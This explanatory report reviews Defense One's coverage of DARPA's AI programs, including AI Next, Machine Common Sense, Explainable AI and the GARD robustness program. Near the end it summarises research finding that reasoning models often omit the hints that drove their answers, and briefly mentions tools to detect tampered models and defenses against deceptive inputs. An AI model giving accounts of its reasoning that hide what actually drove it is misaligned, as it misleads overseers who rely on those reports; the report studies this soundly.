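# Defense One's coverage of DARPA's artificial intelligence programs

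## What is Defense One, and how does it cover DARPA?

Defense One is an American news website about defense and national security, published since 2013 mainly for people who work in or around the US government. It regularly covers military technology, including the work of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA has funded work on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programs. One of the existing programs was Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021 and sought AI whose decisions users can understand and appropriately trust. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a prize competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws on their own.

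### The site and its readers

Atlantic Media and its Government Executive Media Group launched Defense One in July 2013. Its first executive editor, Baron, promised in *Letter from the Editor* (2013) to cover global threats, the politics of security, how large government institutions are run, and how fast-moving technology influences defense strategy. He also devoted a channel, Ideas, to opinion. He began with a newsroom of three people, according to *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) by GovExec, as the parent company is now called.

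The public figures on Defense One's readership come from its parent company, GovExec. GovExec reported in *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* (2021) that 77% of the audience came from the executive branch, Congress and the military. In its 2023 anniversary piece, it reported well over a million page views a month and a tenfold rise in 2022 for the channels on policy and on science and technology. The figures may well be right, but they also serve as a sales pitch, since the anniversary piece closes by inviting companies to attach their brands to the site's events.

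Patrick Tucker, Defense One's science and technology editor, is the reporter to follow on military AI. In October 2023, GovExec announced more coverage of AI and put Tucker in charge of "Genius Machines", a quarterly series on the subject (*Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team*, 2023). Lauren C. Williams, now listed as business editor, led the coverage of defense IT at the time. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Tucker wrote about software agents for military targeting and worries over who governs them.

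### Whose stories are they?

Some articles on defenseone.com first ran in one of its sister titles, and readers can easily mistake them for Defense One's own work. The sister titles include Nextgov, which covers technology in the federal government; Route Fifty, which covers state and local government; and Defense Systems, which covers military information technology.

If Nextgov and Defense One carry the same text, it counts as one report of the facts, not two that confirm each other. A republished story is evidence that Defense One's editors thought it worth their readers' time, but Nextgov chose the questions, did the interviews and is responsible for any mistakes. An old Defense Systems article on the site is weaker evidence of the editors' interest, because the publisher may just keep the archive there.

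The wider trade press has the same problem, sometimes in a worse form. In March 2024 the industry site ASDNews ran *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, a government story that looks like independent coverage of the agency. The original is on the website of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

Searches by headline and by reporter turn up two articles on defenseone.com about DARPA's AI work:

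- **September 2018, republished from Nextgov:** *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’*, on a DARPA scheme for small, quick AI projects. The giveaway is in the text, where a DARPA official "told Nextgov" what she thought.
- **September 2018, from Defense Systems:** *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative*, on the launch of AI Next.

Neither article is an original Defense One report, and the list is certainly incomplete. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat seven other companies' programs and then an experienced Air Force pilot by five rounds to none, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Defense One covered the contest with its own interviews. Tangermann quotes them in *AI Fighter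 Jet Obliterates Human Air Force Pilot in Simulated Dogfight*, an article on the technology site Futurism, and credits Defense One with the result and with remarks by engineers at Heron and Lockheed Martin. So Defense One reported first-hand on DARPA's AI work at least once, and probably much more often. The two articles reflect what is easy to find and cannot support a claim that Defense One neglected any program.

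The dogfight story also shows how secondhand reporting can lose detail. Tangermann repeats a Heron engineer's statement to Defense One that the winning program had been through more than four billion simulations, or about 12 years of flight time. Twelve years is roughly 380 million seconds, which is too short for four billion complete fights, so the engineer presumably meant steps within a simulation, at about ten per second.

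### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays universities and private laboratories to do the research, its officials told journalists, according to the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon’s Next-Generation Technology*. Program managers in each of DARPA's six technical offices run a changing set of research programs and competitions. The managers come from industry, government and universities, and they devise and plan the programs and oversee the teams that carry them out.

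A DARPA program has a stated goal and an end date, and usually several teams pursue the goal in different ways. XAI is typical. Its manager, David Gunning, listed eleven teams in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*. They included Carnegie Mellon University, the contractor Raytheon BBN and the University of California, Berkeley. Each team paired its own kind of explainable model with its own way of presenting explanations to a user. DARPA also launched a smaller format, Artificial Intelligence Exploration, in July 2018. Its projects could receive up to $1 million over 18 months, and the most promising ones could grow into full programs.

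Teams join by answering a public call for proposals, called a broad agency announcement. Some calls serve a single program, while others cover a whole office and stay open for about a year so that outsiders can propose ideas program managers haven't had. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), dated 22 June 2026, is an office-wide call. According to the government's listing, it closes on 22 June 2027, offers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and does not require applicants to share the cost.

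With a contract or grant, DARPA picks a team based on its plan and funds the work whether or not the plan succeeds. In a prize challenge, the agency instead awards money to whoever performs best at the end. A month before naming the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA (2025) announced $8.5 million in prizes for the final, including $4 million for first place. A challenge also produces a public ranking of systems on the same task, which research programs often lack.

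Both of the 2018 articles above cover program launches. When a DARPA program launches, it has a goal, a budget and officials who believe in both, but no results. A reporter can ask outside researchers what they think of the goal, but cannot yet compare it with what the teams produced.

### An office that keeps changing its name

Much of DARPA's AI research belongs to a single office. During AI Next, XAI and the AI Cyber Challenge, it was called the Information Innovation Office (I2O). On 20 May 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that the office was "once again" the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

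The original IPTO dates from the 1960s and had a part in the beginnings of AI and computer networking, according to *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026), from the military technology site DefenseScoop. The name had been revived once before. Gunning's timeline of DARPA's contributions to AI shows an IPTO in the 1960s under J. Licklider and another in the 2000s under Tony Tether, before I2O takes over in the 2010s.

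DARPA says it made the latest change to return to first principles of computing. The office keeps its work on information technology and adds more on what the agency calls megasystems, such as supply chains and power grids, to find their hidden weaknesses. According to DefenseScoop, DARPA put the office's general call for proposals on hold during the transition. The hold ended with the call of 22 June.

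AI remains a main line of the office's work under either name. Matt Turek, then its deputy director, said in March 2024 that about 70% of DARPA's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. In its older self-description, DARPA's *About the Information Innovation Office*, the office put trustworthy AI at the center of its research, including AI that skilled and well-funded opponents are trying to attack. The office uses "trustworthy" to mean that people can trust a system with their lives "and not be foolish to do so" (DARPA, 2023). In its current description, DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, it still promises soldiers trustworthy and understandable systems, and it also aims to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests.

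On that page, however, DARPA now calls the systems "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of AI. An undated notice explains that DARPA is updating its communications under Executive Order 14434. The notice must be later than 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the order, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition includes a decent spam filter. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a reader could easily mistake the new term for a claim about what DARPA has built. Michael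 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, and the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

DARPA's edits fit this reading. In an earlier version of the office's page, the first research area was "AI innovation and Execution". It is now "SI Innovation and Execution", and its description is the same except for the new term. The page also lists SI Forge, a research program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced on 1 June 2026 as AI Forge (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). The AI Cyber Challenge has kept its name on the same page. Giella found similar mixtures at the State Department and the Department of Energy. Anyone looking up DARPA's work therefore has reason to search under both terms and not to take the newer one as a sign of capability.

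### The three waves of AI

DARPA sorts the history of AI into three "waves," a term that matters more than the other two DARPA terms because the agency used it to justify AI Next.

In the first wave, engineers write the rules by hand. Tax-preparation software is the standard example. It asks whether you have children or own a house, and each answer determines which of an expert's if-then rules it applies next. Such systems reason well about narrow problems, but according to Gunning, they cannot learn and they handle uncertainty poorly. John Everett, deputy director of I2O at the time of AI Next, called them "brittle," meaning that they tend to fail in cases the rule-writers did not foresee.

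The second wave is statistical learning, illustrated here by face recognition. Nobody can write rules that pick out one person's face in every light and from every angle. Engineers instead choose a type of statistical model and train it on a very large number of examples until it can separate one face from another using patterns in the data. The results can be excellent, but Gunning found that these systems lacked any sense of context and had only a minimal ability to reason. A program might identify the breed of a dog in a photograph but be unable to infer that dogs need to eat.

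Third-wave systems would adapt to context. They would build models that explain how some part of the world works, and use those models to learn and reason when given a new task. The National Press Foundation gives the example of a household robot whose owner tells it to "pick up the living room". A person understands that this means the toys and newspapers, not the sofa. The robot would need common sense to understand this, and in DARPA's view neither hand-written rules nor training on examples had supplied it.

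DARPA devised the three-wave scheme and uses it to describe its own history. Gunning's timeline runs from early expert systems such as MYCIN, through deep learning, to XAI as part of the third wave. The first two waves are named after methods that engineers were already using in 2018, but the third is named after an ability, without specifying which method would produce it.

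## What did Defense One report about the AI Next campaign, and did its premise hold?

The shorter of the two September 2018 articles, from Defense Systems, relays the announcement of AI Next by Steven Walker, then DARPA's director. The longer one, from Nextgov, covers AI Exploration, the scheme for small, quick projects, and does not mention AI Next. In it, two DARPA officials explain why they thought the AI of the day would fall short. AI Next rested on the same premise, that statistical learning, the second of DARPA's three waves of AI, would not give machines common sense. The premise turned out to be wrong for the everyday kind of common sense that the officials talked about.

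### The two articles

Walker announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, at DARPA's 60th anniversary symposium. Defense One named three of the existing programs that would share the money: XAI; Communicating with Computers, on how people and machines work together; and Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems, on machine learning for radio signals. None of the three appears in DARPA's press release (2018), so Defense One added a little to what the release contained.

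The item's opening lines also assign the funding to third-wave research, although much of the campaign was about making second-wave AI more robust and putting it to use. The item closes with Walker's remark that the agency must "expeditiously create and transition projects from idea to practice". In the release, that sentence introduces AI Exploration, which the item doesn't mention, so the remark sounds like a platitude.

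In the longer article, Defense One reported that John Everett thought AI was only as good as its data, and that common sense did not exist as data a machine could read. He also worried that engineers were building systems whose inner workings they did not understand, which made mistakes hard to correct. Valerie Browning, director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, added that a trained system is essentially frozen, so changing what it does requires retraining. Everett expected the rapid progress of recent years to slow. He thought companies would keep turning known methods into products, while DARPA looked "where people aren't looking".

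Everyone quoted in the two articles worked for DARPA. The longer one explains well what the agency believed, but neither article covers whether outside researchers agreed.

Two later articles on defenseone.com continue the story, bringing the total to four, but neither is an original Defense One report. *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) draws on an interview that David Gunning gave to GCN, a technology publication for government readers. Route Fifty ran the same story as *Can common sense be built into AI?* (2018). *Inside DARPA's Ambitious 'AI Next' Program* (2019) is a Nextgov interview with Browning.

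### What the $2 billion covered

The headline figure included money for existing programs, though DARPA's release doesn't say how much. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker described AI Next at the launch as a five-year plan of almost $2 billion that would comprise all of the agency's AI investments. By that description, AI Next was largely a name for DARPA's AI budget over five years, including money that programs such as XAI would have received anyway.

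MeriTalk reported that Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, later put the campaign at about $400 million a year. *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018) gave the agency's budget request for fiscal 2019 as $3.4 billion, so AI Next was roughly an eighth of it. Browning thought this was about right, because it let DARPA start programs at a pace researchers could respond to.

Relabeling was a wider concern at the time. The number of AI programs in the federal budget rose so fast in fiscal 2020 that Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* asked whether agencies in general were inflating their AI work to improve their chances of funding. DARPA had at least been open about including existing programs. Federal Budget IQ lists $314 million of "core" AI funding for DARPA in fiscal 2025, but that category excludes AI work within other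 kinds of research, so the lower number isn't evidence of a cut.

Sources count DARPA's AI programs differently. In its release, DARPA counted more than 20 programs that advanced AI itself and more than 60 that applied it to something else, such as finding software flaws. Together these match the 80 AI-related programs, out of 250, that Walker cited at the launch. Mobility Engineering Technology's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* tied the $2 billion to the "over 20" programs alone. A later DARPA page, *AI Next*, which marks the campaign as complete, refers to a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs".

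The most likely explanation is that the portfolio grew. In the release, DARPA promised several new calls for proposals within a year, and it had issued ten by July 2019. Zoldi (2026) gives a third figure, writing that the 2018 investment launched 130 programs. The figure appears in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*, a report on a talk by DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell. It would be more than half the agency's 2018 portfolio, so it may include smaller efforts such as AI Exploration topics.

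The campaign had five aims, which DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* explains:

- New capabilities: use AI to speed up the Pentagon's own business. The release's examples were vetting a security clearance in a week and approving software for use in a day.
- Robust AI: find out how and when AI systems fail, so that forces in the field can rely on them.
- Adversarial AI: protect machine learning from corrupted training data, cyberattack and altered inputs that would never fool a person.
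- High-performance AI: get more computing from less electricity, and more learning from fewer labeled examples.
- Next-generation AI: build systems that explain themselves and reason with common sense.

Only the last of these is plainly third-wave research. The others mostly improve or apply methods that already existed.

### How AI Exploration worked

DARPA used AI Exploration to test ideas before committing to large programs. Browning said in the 2019 interview that the agency sometimes saw a promising area but had key questions to settle first, and ordinary government contracting was too slow for that.

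After DARPA posted a topic, researchers had 30 days to respond, and DARPA signed agreements with the winners within another 60, Highnam told reporters in July 2019 (*DARPA's 'AI Next' Program Bearing Fruit*, a column on the meeting reposted by the blog Asymmetric Dialogue). Each winning team then had 18 months and up to $1 million to show that its concept was feasible, according to DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018). The team did not have to finish a prototype. If DARPA liked the result, it could pay for further work on one, according to *DARPA Sets Up Fast Track for Third Wave AI* (Feldman, 2018).

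The first topic, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction, was ambitious for a project of that size. It was meant to produce software that generates, tests and refines its own scientific hypotheses.

Defense One's September 2018 article correctly reported the funding and the 18-month timeline but left out the 90-day start, which was the most unusual part. Highnam pointed out that a graduate student could help write a proposal, get the funds and do the work within a one- or two-year degree. By July 2019 DARPA had awarded about $50 million this way, and each award was capped at $1 million, so there were around 50 awards or more. The agency renewed the scheme that August and continued it under AI Forward, the successor to AI Next.

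### Could statistical learning produce common sense?

DARPA strongly criticized second-wave AI. Walker said in the release that training had to "cover every eventuality", which was costly and ultimately impossible. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the real breakthrough would not come until machines could acquire common sense. Defense One's longer article gives the example of a program that can identify a dog's breed but not its need for food.

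In October 2018, DARPA started Machine Common Sense, a program to address this problem. It followed two strategies, which DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* compares to a child and a research librarian. In the first, systems would learn from experience about objects, places and other agents, as infants do. In the second, they would read the web to build a store of everyday facts for answering questions. Gunning favored the first strategy, telling GCN that "the magic answer" was somewhere in what children know at the age of one.

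The librarian's target was a score on a test the Allen Institute for AI had written, with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in ordinary situations, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage. The best systems got about 55% right. Gunning said 90% would be desirable but hoped for only 70% to 75% by the end of the four-year program.

The child's tests came from developmental psychology. Babies look longer at events that seem physically impossible, so psychologists can infer what babies expect. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the method for machines, which rated how plausible short videos were. In one task, an object crosses a room and passes behind two screens. In the impossible version, it never appears in the gap between them. The evaluators varied one feature at a time,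 such as the object's path or whether the system had seen it in training, to find out what caused a failure.

The results were modest. On average, the systems did worse on possible scenes when screens hid the object part of the time, and worse when someone tossed the object than when it moved in a straight line. Some systems handled unfamiliar objects better than others. All of them misclassified possible scenes as impossible more often than the reverse. Another team's paper, *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), tested whether machines could judge an agent's behavior from its goals and preferences, and found that recent deep-learning models fell short of infants.

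DARPA (2022) reported that robotic systems trained only in simulation had improved at grasping objects, getting past obstacles and changing speed. But Howard Shrobe, who then managed the program, told C4ISRNET (2022) that AI still lacked much of what people just know. In the abstract for a later talk on the program, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, Moore, an evaluator, also promised to discuss weaknesses the program had exposed, but gave no scores.

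The premise looks sound until the arrival of language models, which are second-wave technology. Matt Turek explained in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that they learn to predict the next word or word fragment from essentially all the data on the internet.

Google published one of the early ones, BERT, in the same month as Gunning's interview. It scored about 86% on the Allen Institute's test, well above what he hoped to see years later. That score overstated BERT's ability because the wording of the wrong answers gave them away. BERT got fewer than half the questions right on a harder version released in 2019, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95% on that version in 2023. Some test questions may have leaked into the training text, but that cannot explain why current models also handle new questions. A chatbot of 2025 or 2026 can identify a dog in a photograph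 and say that it needs food and roughly how much.

Everett was right that nobody had a dataset of common sense, but he and many others missed how much common sense ordinary writing contains. Training a model to predict the next word also removes most of the labeling that DARPA considered prohibitively expensive, because the correct answer is already in the text. Of the program's two strategies, the librarian strategy came closer to what worked, although DARPA had imagined a store of facts rather than a model that absorbs them in training.

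There is a fair case that language models are the third wave. They adapt to context and can pick up a new task from a few examples, which Feldman listed among the third wave's defining abilities. DARPA had a reasonable idea of what the next AI would do, but language models gained these abilities through more statistical learning, and DARPA had expected to need something else.

The infant tests are a separate matter because explaining in words that a ball still exists behind a screen is different from tracking the ball on video. The published results from 2021 and 2022 also come from older systems. They don't show that the premise held or how the models of 2026 would do.

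DARPA's own research teams adopted second-wave methods in large numbers. In 2018, 80 of the agency's 250 programs, about a third, were AI-related, and Highnam still gave the share as a third in July 2019. By about 2021 he put it at around half, and in 2024 Turek put it at 70%. Turek's figure includes autonomy, so part of the rise may come from a broader definition.

Most of the growth was in using AI rather than inventing it. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* gives the same 70% figure and counts more than 30 programs that advance AI, up from more than 20 in 2018. Highnam called the spread "organic", saying teams had moved to these techniques because they worked best. The 70% figure is more than two years old, and the share may well be higher now.

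### Ability is not reliability

DARPA's best answer is that a system can have common sense most of the time and still be unfit for a soldier to depend on. A 5% error rate hardly matters in a chat about dogs, but a commander who acted on a hundred recommendations from a model that is right 95% of the time would follow about five bad ones without knowing which ones they were.

Turek said at CSIS that tools that summarize documents could help with bureaucracy, but that this was "a far cry" from a life-or-death decision or even a recommendation. Companies can choose where to use AI first, he said, but an opponent may deny the military that choice. He was also not certain that scaling up existing methods would produce anything like human-level intelligence, though he admitted that he did not know how far those methods could go.

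The agency was giving this answer before language models succeeded. In its 2018 release, it complained that second-wave systems came with "limited performance guarantees". Browning told Nextgov in 2019 that AI fails in ways people would not, and that she wanted systems that could alert a human partner when a situation was new to them. Highnam said that year that second-wave AI was not ready for safety-critical use on its own.

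So the argument from reliability is consistent and stronger than the argument from common sense, but it supports a different campaign. It justifies the work on robust and adversarial AI, which would have been worth doing even if no third wave were expected. It also leaves open whether fixing unreliability requires a new kind of AI or better testing and engineering of the present kind.

DARPA now seems to lean toward the second. Zoldi reports that Winchell said in May 2026 that the agency was not trying to compete with companies that build the most advanced models. Its work includes research on much faster, less power-hungry AI and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a model behaves. DARPA's AI Quantified program is looking for mathematical foundations for assessing the safety and capability of generative AI, according to GovCon Wire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs*.

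## How did DARPA try to make military AI explainable and hard to fool?

DARPA worked on explanation and deception in separate programs. Explainable AI (XAI) was meant to help people judge when to believe a machine. Its teams found that explanations can help, though mainly on hard tasks and when the machine is wrong. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, was meant to protect machines from opponents who try to mislead them. It produced defenses and free testing tools, but in 2025 DARPA still considered the security risks of AI on the battlefield largely unknown and started another program, SABER, to investigate them.

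### XAI in the press

Of the five articles found on the site, Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) covers XAI most fully. Like the item on AI Next, it comes from Defense Systems. It relies mostly on DARPA's call for proposals, in which the agency blamed the difficulty of understanding AI partly on "AI's success". People could follow the logic of early AI systems, but those systems cost more than they were worth. Newer systems worked better because they built their own internal representations of the data, which people cannot easily read. The article also links XAI to the Pentagon's plans for teams of people and machines, and to an Air Force contract on trust in autonomous systems.

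Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* covered the same call and stated more clearly that users should be able to find out why a system did something, when it fails and when to trust it. Nextgov also reported that DARPA wanted research on the psychology of explanation, such as whether a machine should use analogies or examples.

Neither article quotes anyone outside DARPA. Two years later, Defense One's item on AI Next described XAI in a single clause, as "an effort to make AI less of a black box". That description is fair but incomplete, because DARPA planned to judge XAI by how well people worked with the system afterward, and some of XAI's methods did not reveal an AI system's inner workings.

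### How the program worked

According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, DARPA wanted systems that could explain their decisions, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in the future. The last goal is the most demanding. A plausible reason for one decision does little to help an operator decide whether to send the machine out again.

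The program had two test problems, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, software picks out items from a mass of video, images and text, and an intelligence analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a simulated drone or vehicle did on a mission, then decides which tasks to give it next. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the two problems matched two military needs with two kinds of machine learning: classification, which sorts inputs into categories, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Of the eleven development teams, five worked on data analysis, three on autonomy and three on both.

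The difficulty was that the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. A decision tree, which is a branching list of questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a deep neural network with its very large number of learned values. Gunning and Aha drew this trade-off as a chart, but they called it "notional", so it illustrates an expectation and reports no measurements. DARPA funded three strategies for getting around it:

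- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that its parts correspond to things people recognize. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify the answer "bicycle" by pointing to both.
- Interpretable models have a structure that a person can follow from the start. The team at the University of California, Los Angeles, used graphs that break a scene into its parts and their causes.
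- Model induction experiments on a finished model and builds a simpler one that approximates it. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts to find out which ones changed a pedestrian detector's answer.

Model induction works on almost any system, but Gunning acknowledged to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the simpler model may not match what the original does. He also gave an example of a mistake that an explanation can catch. Software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Testing it on similar pictures would not have exposed the mistake.

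A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In its model, an explanation improves the user's mental picture of how the system works. A better picture helps the user do the task and, eventually, know when to rely on the system. Any of these steps can fail, so the team proposed separate measures of explanation quality, user satisfaction, the accuracy of the mental picture, task performance, and appropriate trust.

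The word "appropriate" matters because a smooth explanation of a wrong answer might score well on satisfaction but would lead the user to trust an answer they shouldn't.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, planned for the teams to compare four conditions. People would use the new system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations would isolate the effect of the explanations. The teams would also compare it with the standard system to see whether they had given up accuracy to make their models explainable.

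### What the user studies found

Turek, then the program's manager, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021, that about 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the others worked through it on their own.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong and especially valuable in unusual cases, which is encouraging because that is when a soldier most needs a warning. However, the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it is unclear how large the benefit was.

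He does give numbers for a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, called guided zoom. It compares the evidence behind a network's decision with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can correct the answer if the two don't fit. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% at identifying birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% for dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% for aircraft. These gains are modest, but they show that tools built for explanation don't have to reduce accuracy. They don't settle the trade-off on the chart, because guided zoom adds a check to an ordinary network rather than replacing it with a simpler one.

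In another Berkeley project, people could advise a self-driving car through written rules. This improved safety and raised users' trust much more than explanations alone did. That makes sense, since users can't fix a mistake just by having it explained to them.

Carnegie Mellon University built a tool to help people spot models that someone had secretly tampered with. A person using it did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 working alone. So explanation was already useful against deception, although DARPA ran separate programs for the two.

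Evidence from outside the program is less favorable. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes user studies in which popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's decisions in the real-world uses that had motivated the methods. The studies were not meant to evaluate XAI's own systems, but the result fits Turek's warning that the benefit depends on the task. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that much of the field never tests whether its explanations help people. DARPA deserves credit for requiring user studies from the beginning.

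### Can radiologists predict an algorithm?

The XAI study *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of a neural network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. According to Turek's slides, the condition is common among battlefield injuries. The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student.

The team used a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats explanation as a teacher's choice of examples. For each X-ray it considered 10,000 random sets of four earlier images. Each set contained one correct detection, one correct all-clear, one false alarm and one miss. The method scores a set by this rule:

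P_T(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P_T(D)

Θ is the AI's verdict on the new X-ray and D is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner that had seen only those examples would reach the same verdict. The learner was a second copy of the model, fitted only to the four images. P_T(D) is any preference the teacher already has among the sets. The team had none, so the best set was the one most likely to lead the learner to the AI's verdict.

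Each participant first diagnosed an X-ray. They then looked at the four examples, each with the true diagnosis and the AI's answer, and at a heat map of the areas of the X-ray the AI had reacted to. Finally, they predicted the AI's answer for the X-ray. They were right on six of eight images on average, and nobody scored below five. The AI was wrong on half of the images by design, so a doctor who diagnosed every one correctly and assumed the AI agreed would have scored only four.

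In the next part, participants saw the AI's verdict and decided whether to certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25 cases, they gave agreement with the AI as a reason, so they had probably made the same error, and an explanation is a weak safeguard against errors that the person and the AI share.

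Folke and colleagues concluded that the explanations worked, but their experiment can't really establish that. It never tested participants without explanations, though the program's own evaluation plan included such a condition. Adding the four examples to the heat map made no reliable difference to certification. The heat map also showed the AI's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where the disease was, which the AI uses to derive its verdict, so participants may have predicted the verdict largely by reading it off the map. The study covered only eight people and one disease, so it is at most a promising pilot.

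### Are people any easier to explain?

Some critics think explainable AI requires more of machines than anyone requires of soldiers. Kovite (2019), a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army reserve lawyer, argues in *I, Black Box* that people are bad at explaining their own decisions. In one psychology experiment she cites, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box, and none mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes asked them to justify choosing the one they had rejected. Only a quarter noticed the switch, and the others readily gave reasons.

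In one of Kovite's military cases, from 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan reported men building a fighting position, one of them armed, and called in an air attack. The people they had seen were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had been attacked in the area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this affected what they saw. She argues that a well-designed algorithm would weigh longer-term data and, if explainable, would be easier to correct than a person.

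Kovite is right that human explanations are a low bar, but her case for machines depends on their explanations being accurate, which is uncertain. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran something close to the detergent experiment on language models. They added hints to questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old, and written reasoning differs from a heat map. Still, a machine can evidently give a sensible account of a decision and leave out what drove it, much as the students did.

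### Does lawful use require explanations?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers what DARPA's program could contribute to each requirement. In simulated tests, explanations would show which cues a weapon used and how it handled unfamiliar ones, so commanders could judge where it was fit to operate. They would not improve the weapon's ability to recognize a civilian. She also suggests that a weapon could be programmed to fire only if its explanation met set criteria.

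Perhaps her strongest point is about accountability. If an operator reviews a system's explanations before delegating a task to it, investigators can trace responsibility for a failure to that decision. Without explanations, it may be impossible to tell what went wrong.

This makes explanations valuable for lawful use, but it doesn't show that the law requires them. A commander could also gain confidence from extensive testing, as people do with many devices they don't understand. Explanations are needed most where tests cannot cover the conditions of use, as is often the case in warfare. Making the decision to fire depend on the explanation is risky, because an inaccurate explanation could then lead to an unlawful attack.

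### Making AI hard to fool

An explanation also won't stop an opponent from feeding a system misleading inputs. A robust system keeps working correctly when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it, and GARD dealt with deception. When DARPA announced the program, it described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" because defenses seemed harder to develop than attacks, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*. A typical defense worked against one kind of attack, and attackers then found another.

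According to DARPA's *GARD*, the program therefore aimed to develop a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, build defenses against broad classes of attack, and test those defenses in realistic scenarios. Testing mattered because a defense can look strong until someone attacks it competently. The teams, which included IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, released a shared testbed called Armory, a toolbox for evaluating and defending models, and a set of images for testing object detectors. Google also published practice defenses that researchers can use to learn how to evaluate their own.

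In March 2024, Turek told CSIS that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for use across the military. He called the defenses state of the art, but attackers have usually been ahead in this field, so that does not mean the defenses are strong. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The handover is a real result for a research program, but it does not show how well the tools protect any particular weapon or sensor.

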